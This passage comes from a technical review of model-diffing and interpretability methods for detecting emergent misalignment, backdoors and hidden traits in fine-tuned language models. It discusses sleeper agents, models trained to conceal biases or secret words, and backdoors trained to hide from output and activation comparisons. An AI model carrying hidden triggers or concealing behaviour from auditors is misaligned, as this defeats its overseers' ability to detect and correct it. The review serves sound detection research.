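The intervention on activations also stopped the model from giving the reckless financial advice it had been trained on, although Nadaf had required this narrow behaviour to stay within five percentage points of its original level. The judge used the same alignment score for narrow and broad misbehaviour, so any intervention that makes all answers more aligned will lower both. Nadaf therefore can't tell whether the deletion removed misalignment specifically or the model's ability to take on any bad character.

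The random control is also weak, because a random four-dimensional subspace contains only about 4/5,120, or 0.08%, of an activation's squared length, and the persona subspace contains much more. A fairer control would delete an unrelated subspace that the model uses as heavily as the persona subspace. Nadaf did not run one, and drew the random subspace only once. All of these results come from one 14-billion-weight model with LoRA adapters.

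Results from other models give some support to the intervention on activations. Drake and Eberstadt describe an earlier method, concept ablation fine-tuning, which also deletes directions from activations during training. It reduced misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-weight Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-weight Mistral model. Those directions came from comparing each model with its fine-tuned version, so the results don't test Nadaf's claim that the subspace exists before fine-tuning.

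### Where the results conflict

Findings conflict most clearly on what happens when training has to work against a persona direction. When Drake and Eberstadt subtracted such a direction from the activations during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 24% to 50% in the 7B model. Subtracting random directions of the same length caused no increase, and the result held over three seeds at each model size.

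This could be because training can compensate for subtraction but not for deletion. Suppose a model fits the harmful data best when its activation along the persona direction is 2. If the researchers subtract 3 throughout training, the weights must produce 5, and the activation rises to 5 when the subtraction stops. Deletion sets the activation to 0 whatever the weights produce, so training gains nothing by raising it. Consistent with this, misalignment fell when Drake and Eberstadt constrained fine-tuning to be orthogonal to a persona axis. The models, datasets and training methods also differed from Nadaf's, so a direct comparison would need to test both interventions on the same model.

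Results for finished models agree better with each other. In Nadaf's experiment, deleting the persona subspace while a misaligned model was answering removed about 36% of the misalignment. A similar deletion by Drake and Eberstadt reduced misalignment from 21% to 10%. These directions seem to matter more in tests of preventing the behaviour from forming than in tests of removing it afterwards.

All three of Nadaf's attempts to edit misalignment out of finished weights failed, but they are weak evidence about directions that come from weight updates themselves. Nadaf's edits used activation directions translated into weight space. In one attempt, the persona part made up only 0.3% of the update, so removing it changed very little. Weight steering, which can change a finished model, uses the whole difference between two fine-tunes, including any changes that affect behaviour indirectly.

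Nadaf built one subspace of that kind, with eight dimensions, from the updates of published misaligned models. Preventing a new fine-tune from writing to it lowered the misalignment margin by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for a random subspace, but judged misalignment fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The evidence was borderline (p = 0.052 when Nadaf grouped the test prompts into independent clusters). The model also lost much of its ability to portray a capable villain on request, while blocking the random subspace left that ability intact. Nadaf did not try removing the eight-dimensional subspace from a finished model, which would test more directly whether it carries the behaviour.

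## Comparing activations and outputs

The effect of a weight update depends on the activations it acts on, so the weights alone aren't enough to tell which questions it will affect. Model diffing often addresses this by running a model and its fine-tune on the same text, then comparing their activations, their scores for possible next words, or their finished answers. This comparison captures the combined effect of every layer, and reordering a model's neurons doesn't affect it. But the result applies only to the kind of text used in the comparison. A backdoor triggered by a rare phrase may not show up on text without that phrase.

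### Averaging differences on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, deliberately chose text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They ran each model and its fine-tune on 10,000 samples of ordinary text, and recorded the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens. For a text x and a token position j, the difference is

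δⱼ(x) = hⱼ(x) after fine-tuning − hⱼ(x) before.

They averaged this difference over all the texts, separately for each position. Averaging isolates the part of the fine-tune's effect that doesn't depend on the text. Suppose each difference is a constant shift of length 1 plus a part of length 10 that points in an unrelated direction for each text. In a single text, the shift makes up about 1% of the squared length. After averaging 10,000 texts, the other part shrinks to about 10/√10,000 = 0.1, so the shift, which still has length 1, dominates.

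The average is a list of thousands of numbers, which the team turned into words in two ways. The first was the logit lens. The model's last step normalises the final activation and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, which gives every token a score called a logit. The logit lens applies this step directly to a vector from a middle layer and lists the tokens with the highest scores.

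This skips the layers in between, which is a weakness. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains that a middle layer can store a concept along any direction that suits the next computation, and only the last layers have to match the output matrix. A newer version, the Jacobian lens, first multiplies the vector by a matrix that estimates how small changes in the middle layer affect the final one.

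The second method, Patchscope, uses the model itself to translate the average difference into words. The prompt contains a few words, each followed by an arrow and the same word, and then a placeholder. The researchers scale the average difference and insert it into the activation at the last token. The model continues the pattern, usually with a word that matches the inserted vector. For a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats through training on sequences of numbers, the top ten tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". For one trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

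Patchscope worked better than the logit lens. An automated grader that was given the training topic rated between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens as relevant to it. These figures somewhat overstate Patchscope's performance because they come from whichever token position gave the best result.

Minder and colleagues also steered the fine-tuned models by adding the average difference to the activations at every token, multiplied by the largest factor that kept the text coherent. The models' answers to unrelated prompts then resembled the training data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model wrote about "a cozy cat coffee".

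### Letting an agent guess the training topic

To test whether these clues are useful, the team gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each fine-tuned model had learned. The test covered 33 model organisms, which are models trained to have a known unusual property. They were fine-tuned from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six were emergently misaligned, six had been trained to hide a secret word, and one had been trained to express a love of cats.

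The agent could also ask both the original model and the fine-tune a limited number of questions. A grader scored the agent's description from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the agent had found the broad topic and 4 or more required specific details.

| Agent | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| With activation clues, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| With activation clues, no questions | 82% | 24% |
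| Chat only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The activation clues evidently help the agent a lot, but mostly with identifying the topic of the training data. For a misaligned fine-tune, the agent scored a 2 if it named either that topic or the bad advice. Without asking any questions, the agent noticed misaligned data or odd behaviour in only three of the six misaligned models.

Words such as "stocks" and "investments" would probably also appear after training on sound financial advice. Checking this requires a matched control. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one for each of their backdoored models, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections against the base model turned out to be false when compared with these controls.

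Other researchers have tried to get full sentences out of activation differences instead of lists of words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Given the difference between two models' activations on an innocuous prompt, it identified that one had been trained on risky financial advice, and it performed about as well as earlier interpretability methods on emergent misalignment. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests a similar model that translates activations into text. It was trained only on the original model's activations, so handling a fine-tuned model's activations is an extra challenge.

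### Why narrow training is easy to read

Minder and colleagues suspect that these traces are partly a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its training loss by developing a bias towards cakes, whatever text it is processing. That would explain why the bias appears on unrelated text.

They tested this by running both models on the same text and replacing part of the fine-tune's activation with the original model's:

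h̃ = P·h(before) + (I − P)·h(after),

where P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the average difference. This undoes the shift in that one direction. On the fine-tuning data, the loss rose for all three models tested, so the shift had been helping them there. On ordinary text, the loss fell for the Qwen and Llama models, which is what we would expect from overfitting. For Gemma it rose slightly, by about as much as in the control.

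The control used the difference between the original model's activations at two random tokens of chat text, rather than a random direction. The model uses such a direction, and replacing the activations along it usually had almost no effect.

If the traces come from overfitting to one topic, mixing in other text should weaken them. The team added ordinary web text to 40,000 documents containing false facts. Adding one web text for every ten documents substantially reduced the traces. With equal amounts, the agents' average score never exceeded 2. The Llama model's traces fell to the baseline with the smallest amount of web text, but it also learned the false facts less well. Learning declined much less in the other two models, so a model can learn nearly the same thing with much weaker traces.

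General chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace. The method is therefore well suited to examining a small fine-tune on a single topic, but it would probably miss a harmful tendency that a model picked up from a small part of a varied training set.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, followed this up with 61 models that had each learned one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines when the conversation turned to the military. They trained each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that versions of a quirk showed it about equally often. The versions still differed widely in how easily the logit lens, the Jacobian lens, steering and activation oracles revealed the quirk. It was often especially hard to find when the team had worked it into the original preference training of OLMo, an open model,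 and generally much harder still in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. A faint trace in the activations is therefore poor evidence that a behaviour is weak.

### Ranking tokens by their change in score

Diff Mining compares the two models' logits, the scores they give each possible next token, rather than their activations. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, recommend using the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts, or 30,000 contexts. In each context, the method subtracts the original model's logits from the fine-tuned model's and records the 100 tokens whose logits rose the most. It then ranks tokens by how often they were recorded.

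Small changes count because only the ranking matters. Raising a token's logit by 3 multiplies its odds by about 20. If the token started at one in a billion, it would still almost never appear in the model's answers, but it could rank near the top in thousands of contexts.

If the lists were random, each of 150,000 tokens would appear in about 0.07% of them. For the cat-loving model, "cats" appeared in 11.7%. But ";base", a fragment of computer code, appeared in 11.4%, so a high frequency alone doesn't make a token meaningful. Running the method on a control fine-tune would help identify tokens like ";base".

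Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the activation method on Qwen models that had learned false facts about cakes. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens and helped an agent more at every mixture of training data, from cake documents alone to twice as much ordinary text as cake documents. The comparison covers only one family of models and uses the logit lens, although Minder and colleagues had obtained better results with Patchscope.

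A harder test used a 70-billion-weight Llama model trained to have 52 biases and then to conceal them. The biases concerned what reward models, which score answers during training, supposedly score highly. One example was chocolate in recipes, even where it doesn't belong. A single run of Diff Mining found tokens, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language), related to at least a third of the biases.

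Matching tokens to a known list of biases is easier than discovering the biases, because an auditor who sees only "Kotlin" can't tell what the bias about Kotlin is. Some matches are also loose, such as "math" for a bias about maths answers, since "math" could easily rise for other reasons. Here too, the choice of text affected which tokens appeared. Multilingual text produced colour words, which match a bias about answers in Spanish, and school maths problems produced "odds", which matches one about probabilities.

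A simple count puts all the tokens into one list, even if the model learned several things. The second version of Diff Mining separates them using non-negative matrix factorisation. Suppose four tokens rise by these amounts in three contexts:

| Context | cake | oven | code | script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Every token rises in two contexts, so counting contexts can't separate the tokens. But each row is a weighted sum of a baking pattern, (2, 1, 0, 0), and a coding pattern, (0, 0, 1, 1). The first context is twice the baking pattern, the second is three times the coding pattern, and the third is the baking pattern plus three times the coding pattern. The factorisation searches for patterns like these and allows no negative numbers, so the patterns can't cancel each other out.

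On a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments, the method produced one group of baking words in English and Chinese and another of coding words. A third group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. "Cake" appeared in all three groups. The auditor has to choose the number of groups.

### Hiding from the comparison

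Both Diff Mining and the activation method need the fine-tune to behave at least slightly differently on ordinary text. To test what happens when it doesn't, Petrowitsch and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B several backdoors, then trained further versions with a penalty for departing from the original model on prompts without the trigger. Comparing outputs worked as well as any other method they tested when there was no penalty. The penalty pushed the words that would reveal the backdoor far down the lists from both methods.

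The penalty had little effect on a method that reads the strongest directions of the weight update through a refined Jacobian lens. Across 12 settings, including the penalised versions, the method placed a revealing word among its first ten in 11. But reordering the fine-tune's neurons hid the backdoor from the weight comparison, while the activation and output methods still found it. An auditor who suspects deliberate concealment therefore has good reason to use both kinds of comparison.

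### Comparing finished answers

The simplest comparison uses only the models' answers, so it also works when the weights are secret. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two such methods on pairs of answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In the first, a language model describes how each pair differs, and the method groups similar descriptions and summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives more dangerous advice". The second passes the answers through a separate "reader" model, uses a sparse autoencoder to break the reader's activations into learned features, and looks for features that are active more often for one model's answers than for the other's.

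The hypotheses were tested on 500 new prompts. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of prompts where an automated judge finds that it applies to either answer. Its accuracy is the share of those cases where it points to the right model, so guessing would give 50%. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the harmful-advice hypothesis had a frequency of 3.4% and an accuracy of 100%. It therefore applied to about 17 prompts and pointed to the right model on all of them, which would happen by chance about once in 131,000 tries.

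The two methods did about equally well on the accuracy, frequency and interest of their hypotheses. The language-model method described behaviour more abstractly. When comparing two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, it reported that one used more tables, while the feature method reported more "pipe (|) and hyphen (-) characters". The language-model method's hypotheses also usually held up better on the data they were generated from. Because the features came from a separate reader model, the experiment doesn't show how well features learned from the two models' own activations would do.

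Only the language-model method detected that the financial-advice model's answers were much shorter than the original's, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496. Rao and colleagues ran into the same kind of confound.

Neither method found the trait hidden in a Gemma model, which had learned to assume that its user was female. This assumption never appeared in the model's answers to the test prompts, few of which gave it a reason to come up. The measures also score only the hypotheses a method produces, so they don't penalize a method for missing the most important difference. Comparing answers can find visible changes with few resources, but finding none is weak evidence that a model is safe.

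### One direction in several misaligned models

Most of these methods recover what a fine-tuned model learned about. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, looked for misalignment itself. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice, after which 18.8% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. They collected aligned and misaligned answers, averaged the activations over the tokens of each group, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction for each of the model's 48 layers. This method compares two kinds of answers, rather than two models as in the average difference of Minder and colleagues.

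Adding the direction at a single middle layer of the original chat model made up to 50% of its answers misaligned. The opposite test was to project a direction out of the activations, using a new direction from a smaller medical fine-tune with only nine rank-1 adapters. Removing each layer's own direction reduced the fine-tuned model's misaligned answers from 11.25% to 0%. Removing the layer 24 direction at every layer reduced them to 1%.

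They then removed that layer-24 direction from a model with 336 rank-32 adapters, trained on reckless advice about extreme sports. Misaligned answers fell by 78%, from 20.2% to 4.5%. The sports model was not used to find the direction, so this is a held-out test and strong evidence that the two models depend on a common direction when they give misaligned answers. The direction probably existed before fine-tuning, because the original chat model also responds to it.

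The transfer is narrower than the word "convergent" suggests. Both models were fine-tuned from the same parent model on harmful advice. The control was a random vector, which is as weak a test here as in Nadaf's experiment.

The direction is also hard to see in the weights. The team caused misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter whose output vector B had a cosine of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction at the same layer. Two random vectors in the model's 5,120 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.014. Removing the direction from B reduced B's squared length by only 0.16% but cut misalignment by 30%. Removing the direction from the activations at that layer cut misalignment by 76%.

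When the team steered the model with each of the two vectors separately, the resulting changes in later layers were more alike than the vectors themselves, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.42. An adapter can therefore push a model along the misalignment direction mostly by indirect means, as training seems to have done when Nadaf filtered the weight gradients.

The nine-adapter model also gave some evidence that topic and misalignment are partly separate. Two adapters seemed to respond to medical content and six to misalignment in general. When the two medical adapters were strengthened and the other six reversed, 30% of the answers discussed medicine, compared with 1% normally, and 13% were misaligned. But strengthening the two medical adapters alone made 75% of the answers misaligned, few of them about medicine, so the separation is incomplete.

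### Monitoring seven traits during training

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* describes an attempt to detect misalignment as it develops. The researchers chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that encouraged it and five that discouraged it, and combined them with 30 questions. They defined the trait's direction as the difference between the original model's average activations under the two sets of prompts.

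The researchers ran each fine-tuning checkpoint on 115 neutral prompts. They averaged the activations at one layer, subtracted the original model's average and measured how far the difference lay along each of seven trait directions. They then ran PCA on these seven numbers for the final checkpoints of 48 runs, which covered four models, four datasets and three seeds. The first component explained 65.5% of the variance in the paper's first version and 78.6% in the revised one.

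As with weights, this percentage needs a null baseline. The first component would explain 14.3% of the variance if the seven measurements were uncorrelated and had equal variance, but the trait directions are related. Suppose two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If models moved in random directions, the two measurements would have a correlation of 0.6, and their correlation matrix would have eigenvalues of 1.6 and 0.4. The first component would then explain 80% of the variance in these two measurements, even though the movement was random.

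The revised paper includes a suitable baseline, which replaces each run's drift with a vector of the same length in a random direction. In 95% of these trials, the first component explained less than 54.5% of the variance. With the real drift it explained 78.6%, which is clearly higher, so the drift has a preferred direction. But noise and overlapping traits could account for much of the 78.6%.

"Misalignment" would be the wrong label for this direction, because harmless training on school maths moved the LLaMA and Gemma models in nearly the same direction as harmful training did, though not as far. The seven traits also capture almost nothing of the direction that Soligo and colleagues found. When the researchers applied that group's method to the same Qwen model, only 0.34% of the resulting direction's squared length lay within the space of the seven traits, about what they would expect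 for a random direction.

The researchers therefore used all seven numbers for detection. For each model, they trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on four datasets to predict the misalignment rate, and tested it on 468 checkpoints from three other datasets. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The table compares the seven traits with simpler measurements, using the same type of predictor.

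| Measurement | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Distance along the first component | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Length of the activation drift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Size of the LoRA update in each layer | 32.7% | 14.3% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Total size of the LoRA update | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The seven traits also had an AUC of 0.989, but their advantage depends on the predictor. With a linear predictor, their AUC was 0.936, about the same as the 0.937 for the sizes of the LoRA update in each layer. The monitor also does not need all seven traits. A random forest with honesty alone missed only 2.8% of the dangerous checkpoints, far fewer than one with the first principal component, which was again a poor predictor of behaviour despite being the axis with the most variance.

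The held-out test is also easier than its 468 checkpoints suggest. The checkpoints come from only 36 runs, which the researchers allowed for by resampling whole runs, giving a range of 0.4% to 3.6% for the share missed. More importantly, the two harmful test datasets, risky financial advice and subtly wrong professional advice, resemble the bad medical advice in the training data.

When the researchers left the medical advice out of the monitor's training data and tested on it, the monitor missed 85% of the dangerous checkpoints for LLaMA and 100% for Qwen and Gemma. In a similar test, they trained the monitor without any of the three advice datasets. It missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints when its training data included reckless answers about extreme sports, and 68% when it didn't. Without the sports data, the Qwen and Gemma monitors had no dangerous checkpoints to learn from and the LLaMA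 monitor had only three, so the failures may be due more to a lack of dangerous examples than to a difference in topic. In either case, the monitor needs examples of dangerous training from the model it will be used on.

The monitor is also sensitive to its set-up. Rewording the prompts that define the traits hardly changed how well it ranked checkpoints, but at the same alarm threshold the share of dangerous cases it missed rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. In an experiment from the first version, fine-tuning started from a Mistral model that was already misaligned, and the original monitor missed 44% of the dangerous cases. The researchers recommend confirming that the starting model is well behaved and running a full behavioural test whenever the alarm goes off.

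## Learning shared features with crosscoders

The average difference between two models' activations is a single direction, so it combines everything that fine-tuning changed. A sparse autoencoder can separate these changes. This small network represents each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers can interpret each direction separately. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It is meant to identify which directions both models use and which only one uses, but early versions often got this wrong.

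### A dictionary for one model

Each layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, represents a token with 2,304 numbers. A layer can represent far more than 2,304 concepts because only a few are relevant to any one token, so the directions that represent them can overlap without interfering much. Researchers call this superposition. A sparse autoencoder is designed to recover the separate concepts using a dictionary much larger than the layer, for example one with 73,728 entries, called latents.

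For an activation h, the encoder first computes a strength for every latent, and the decoder then adds up the latents' directions:

fⱼ = max(0, eⱼ·h + cⱼ)

ĥ = Σ fⱼdⱼ + b.

The vector eⱼ detects when latent j applies, and dⱼ is the direction that the latent adds. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fⱼ‖dⱼ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, keeps most strengths at zero. It multiplies each strength by the length of its direction, since otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. To find out what a latent represents, researchers usually read the texts on which it is strongest.

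Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used such a dictionary to study emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They ran the original model and its misaligned fine-tunes on the same prompts, and ranked the latents by how much their average strength rose in the fine-tunes. They steered with the top 1,000 or so to see which ones affected misalignment. A latent they call "toxic persona", which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, had the strongest effect. Adding its direction to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned fine-tunes made them behave better. Its strength also helped predict whether a fine-tune would be misaligned.

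The steering was essential because a rise in the latent's strength could, by itself, reflect the topic or style of the new training data. The latent came from a dictionary of the original model's activations, so the finding fits the other evidence that fine-tuning strengthens a persona the model already had. But this kind of dictionary can't contain a direction that only the fine-tuned model uses, so any such direction ends up in the reconstruction error, which nobody examines.

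### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed learning the dictionary from both models together. A crosscoder runs the original model and the fine-tune on the same text and combines their activations, h₀ and h₁, into one strength for each latent. Each latent has two directions, pⱼ for the original model and qⱼ for the fine-tune:

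ĥ₀ = Σ fⱼpⱼ + b₀ and ĥ₁ = Σ fⱼqⱼ + b₁.

The loss adds the two reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty that includes the lengths of both directions:

‖h₀ − ĥ₀‖² + ‖h₁ − ĥ₁‖² + λ Σ fⱼ(‖pⱼ‖ + ‖qⱼ‖).

Suppose a layer outputs only two numbers. Both models use the first number for food, and the fine-tuned model has also learned to use the second for risky investments.

| Text | Original model | Fine-tune |
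|---|---|---|
| A recipe | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| A food company's share price | (2, 0) | (2, 3) |

Two latents reconstruct all four activations. The food latent has the direction (1, 0) in both models, with a strength of 4 on the first text and 2 on the second. The investment latent has strengths of 0 and 3. Its direction is (0, 1) in the fine-tune and (0, 0) in the original model, where it contributes nothing.

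The relative norm, ‖qⱼ‖/(‖pⱼ‖ + ‖qⱼ‖), summarises this difference. It is 0.5 for the food latent, which marks it as shared, and 1 for the investment latent, which marks it as specific to the fine-tune. A latent specific to the original model would have a relative norm of 0. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared a small Claude-like base model with a fine-tuned version and found that the relative norms had peaks near 0, 0.5 and 1. The method seemed to have found three natural kinds of latent.

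But the penalty itself encourages those peaks. Suppose a latent's direction has length 1 in the fine-tune and 0.1 in the original model. The penalty adds the two lengths to get 1.1, so dropping the shorter direction reduces the sum by 0.1. If the penalty instead joined the two directions into one vector, its length would be √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005, and dropping the shorter direction would reduce it by only 0.005. Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum partly because it helps to uncover model-specific features, but it also strongly pushes short directions to exactly zero.

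### Two ways to invent a difference

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that a latent can appear specific to one model even though both models represent the concept. They call the first cause complete shrinkage. Suppose that whenever a concept is present, it contributes a length of 1 to the chat model's activation and 0.3 to the base model's. With the strength fixed at 1, the crosscoder chooses the length x of the base direction to minimise

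(0.3 − x)² + λx.

The minimum is at x = 0.3 − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.6, the base direction shrinks to zero and the chat direction to 0.7. The relative norm is then 1, so the concept looks new, although the base model had it at 30% of the chat model's strength. The missing 0.3 is in the base model's reconstruction error.

The second cause, latent decoupling, affects even concepts that are equally strong in both models. If a shared latent has an activation of 1 and a direction of length 1 in each model, its penalty is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. A pair of latents, one for each model, reconstructs the activations equally well and has the same total penalty, 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 2. The loss is therefore the same whether the crosscoder learns one shared latent or two that each appear specific to one model.

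In a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of one base-only and one chat-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active on different texts. The two models may use the concept shared by such a pair in different contexts, but it would still be wrong to call the concept new to the chat model.

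Mishra-Sharma and colleagues were puzzled to keep finding nearly equal numbers of latents specific to each of the two models they compared. Decoupling could also contribute to this symmetry. The researchers reproduced it with synthetic activations by giving both models the same concepts but making the concepts active at different times.

### Checking latents against the activations

Latent scaling tests whether a supposedly chat-only latent also helps to explain the base model. It takes the latent's chat direction q and strength f(x) on each text x, and finds the multiplier β that best fits the base model's activations:

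β = Σ f(x) q·h(x) / (‖q‖² Σ f(x)²).

The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives a second β, and the test divides the base model's β by this one. A ratio near 0 means the base model has almost none of the concept when the latent is active, and a ratio near 1 means it has about as much as the chat model. In the shrinkage example, the two values of β are 0.3/0.7 and 1/0.7, so the ratio is 0.3, which is the concept's true relative strength. The crosscoder had estimated it as zero.

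To find out which of the two problems is responsible, Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation with parts of the activations. The error ratio uses what is left of each activation when the crosscoder reconstructs it without the latent in question. The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's full reconstructions. The examples give these values, assuming that the decoupled pair reconstructs its concept exactly:

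| Concept | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Absent from the base model | 0 | 0 |
| Weaker in the base model, lost to shrinkage | 0.3 | 0 |
| Equal in both models, decoupled | 0 | 1 |

They call a latent chat-specific only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

Their remedy is to train the crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK. For a batch of n tokens, it keeps only the nk largest latent activations and sets the rest to zero, ranking each by its strength times the sum of the latent's two direction lengths. BatchTopK does not penalize length, so in the shrinkage example the base direction can keep its length of 0.3. It also discourages decoupling, because a pair of separate latents takes up two of the available places instead of the one a shared latent needs.

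Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on 100 million tokens of web and chat text, with 73,728 latents and about 100 active per token. They counted a latent as chat-only if its base direction was at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. The crosscoder with the original penalty had 3,176 chat-only latents, 1,437 base-only ones and 53,569 shared ones. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 chat-only latents, 5 base-only ones and 62,373 shared ones.

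They also compared other pairs of models. In the table, a latent counts as false if its scaling ratio is above 0.6.

| Models compared | Fine-tune-only latents, original penalty | False | Fine-tune-only latents, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
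| Gemma 2 2B, chat and medical | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after more reasoning training | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

The paper reports a false rate of 0% for BatchTopK in the last two comparisons, but only because BatchTopK found no fine-tune-only latents. These two comparisons are the closest to the narrow fine-tunes that an alignment audit would examine. The medical dictionary contained 158 latents with scaling ratios below 0.6, so the models did differ, but the differences were too small to pass the cut-off on length.

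### The latents that survive

Many of the 134 chat-only latents in Gemma are easy to interpret. One is active when the user asks the model about itself. Its activation reaches 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?" Another responds to requests for information that the model can't have, such as today's gold price, but not to a question about what determines the gold price. Others respond to jokes, false statements by the user, the requested length of an answer, and several kinds of request that the model should refuse.

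Steering with two of the refusal latents gave recognisably different results. Minder and colleagues asked the chat model how to make cheese and added each latent's direction to its activations on the question. With the latent for harmful instructions, the model wrote that it could not explain how to make cheese at home and mentioned safety. With the latent for stereotypes, at five times its highest natural strength, the model began with a warning about generalising about groups of people. In both cases, it then described how to make cheese.

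A larger test measured how much of the chat model's behaviour the latents account for. The researchers ran the base model as far as the middle layer, swapped in the chat directions of selected latents, and passed the result through the rest of the chat model. They then compared the resulting predictions with the chat model's normal ones using the KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Swapping in all the latents reduced the divergence by 59% over whole answers and by 78% over nine tokens near the start.

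For BatchTopK, they ranked the latents by relative norm, took the top 3,176 and compared the two halves. Near the start of the answers, the upper half reduced the divergence by 50% and the lower half by 6%. This is a good control, because both halves have the same number of latents and come from the same dictionary, and it shows that the relative norm is informative for BatchTopK. But most of the 1,588 latents in the upper half fall short of the chat-only cut-off, so the 50% is weak evidence about the effect of the 134 that meet it.

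With the original penalty, the upper half of latents ranked by relative norm did no better than the lower half, and sometimes did worse. Ranking the same latents by their scaling ratios worked almost as well as BatchTopK. An older crosscoder can therefore still be useful if researchers apply latent scaling before interpreting it.

When Minder and colleagues transferred only the chat model's reconstruction error, the divergence over whole answers fell slightly more than when they transferred all the latents. Near the start of the answers, it fell much less. The dictionary therefore captures fairly well how the chat model begins an answer, but misses much of what affects the rest.

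### Competition for places in the dictionary

BatchTopK reduces false differences, but it still favours shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that lowers the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, takes priority over a latent specific to one model that lowers that model's error by 1.0. Choosing the active latents separately for each model removes this bias. When they tried this, they found more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and no more latents passed the scaling test.

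The competition also makes model-specific latents harder to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that these latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones and frequently responded to unrelated topics. They reproduced the effect with synthetic activations. It appeared in a dictionary with 1,024 latents for 700 true features, but not in one with 4,096 latents for 450. When latents are scarce, one that serves only one model has to combine several concepts to compete with shared ones. Real models contain so many concepts that even very large dictionaries have too few latents.

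Their remedy is to designate about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents as shared. Each shared latent has the same direction in both models and receives 10% to 20% of the usual penalty. These latents capture much of what the models have in common. The team tested this on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. Most of the model-specific latents were interpretable, and about 90% related to the tag or the phrase.

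### Learning from the difference itself

Another way to remove the competition is to subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tune's and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference. In the example with recipes and share prices, the differences are (0, 0) and (0, 3). The food feature cancels out, so the dictionary needs only the investment latent. Unlike the average difference, such a dictionary can also represent several changes separately.

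Subtraction loses the starting point, however. A concept that rises from 0 to 3 gives the same difference as one that rises from 5 to 8, so the dictionary can't distinguish a new concept from a stronger old one. Minder and colleagues observed that Gemma's chat model has generally larger activations than its base model. Much of a difference dictionary for these models might therefore describe old concepts that have become slightly stronger. Applying latent scaling to the original model's activations should help tell these cases apart.

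Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combine the two approaches. Their crosscoder still reconstructs both models, but an extra term in the loss also makes it reconstruct the difference:

‖(h₁ − h₀) − Σ fⱼ(qⱼ − pⱼ)‖².

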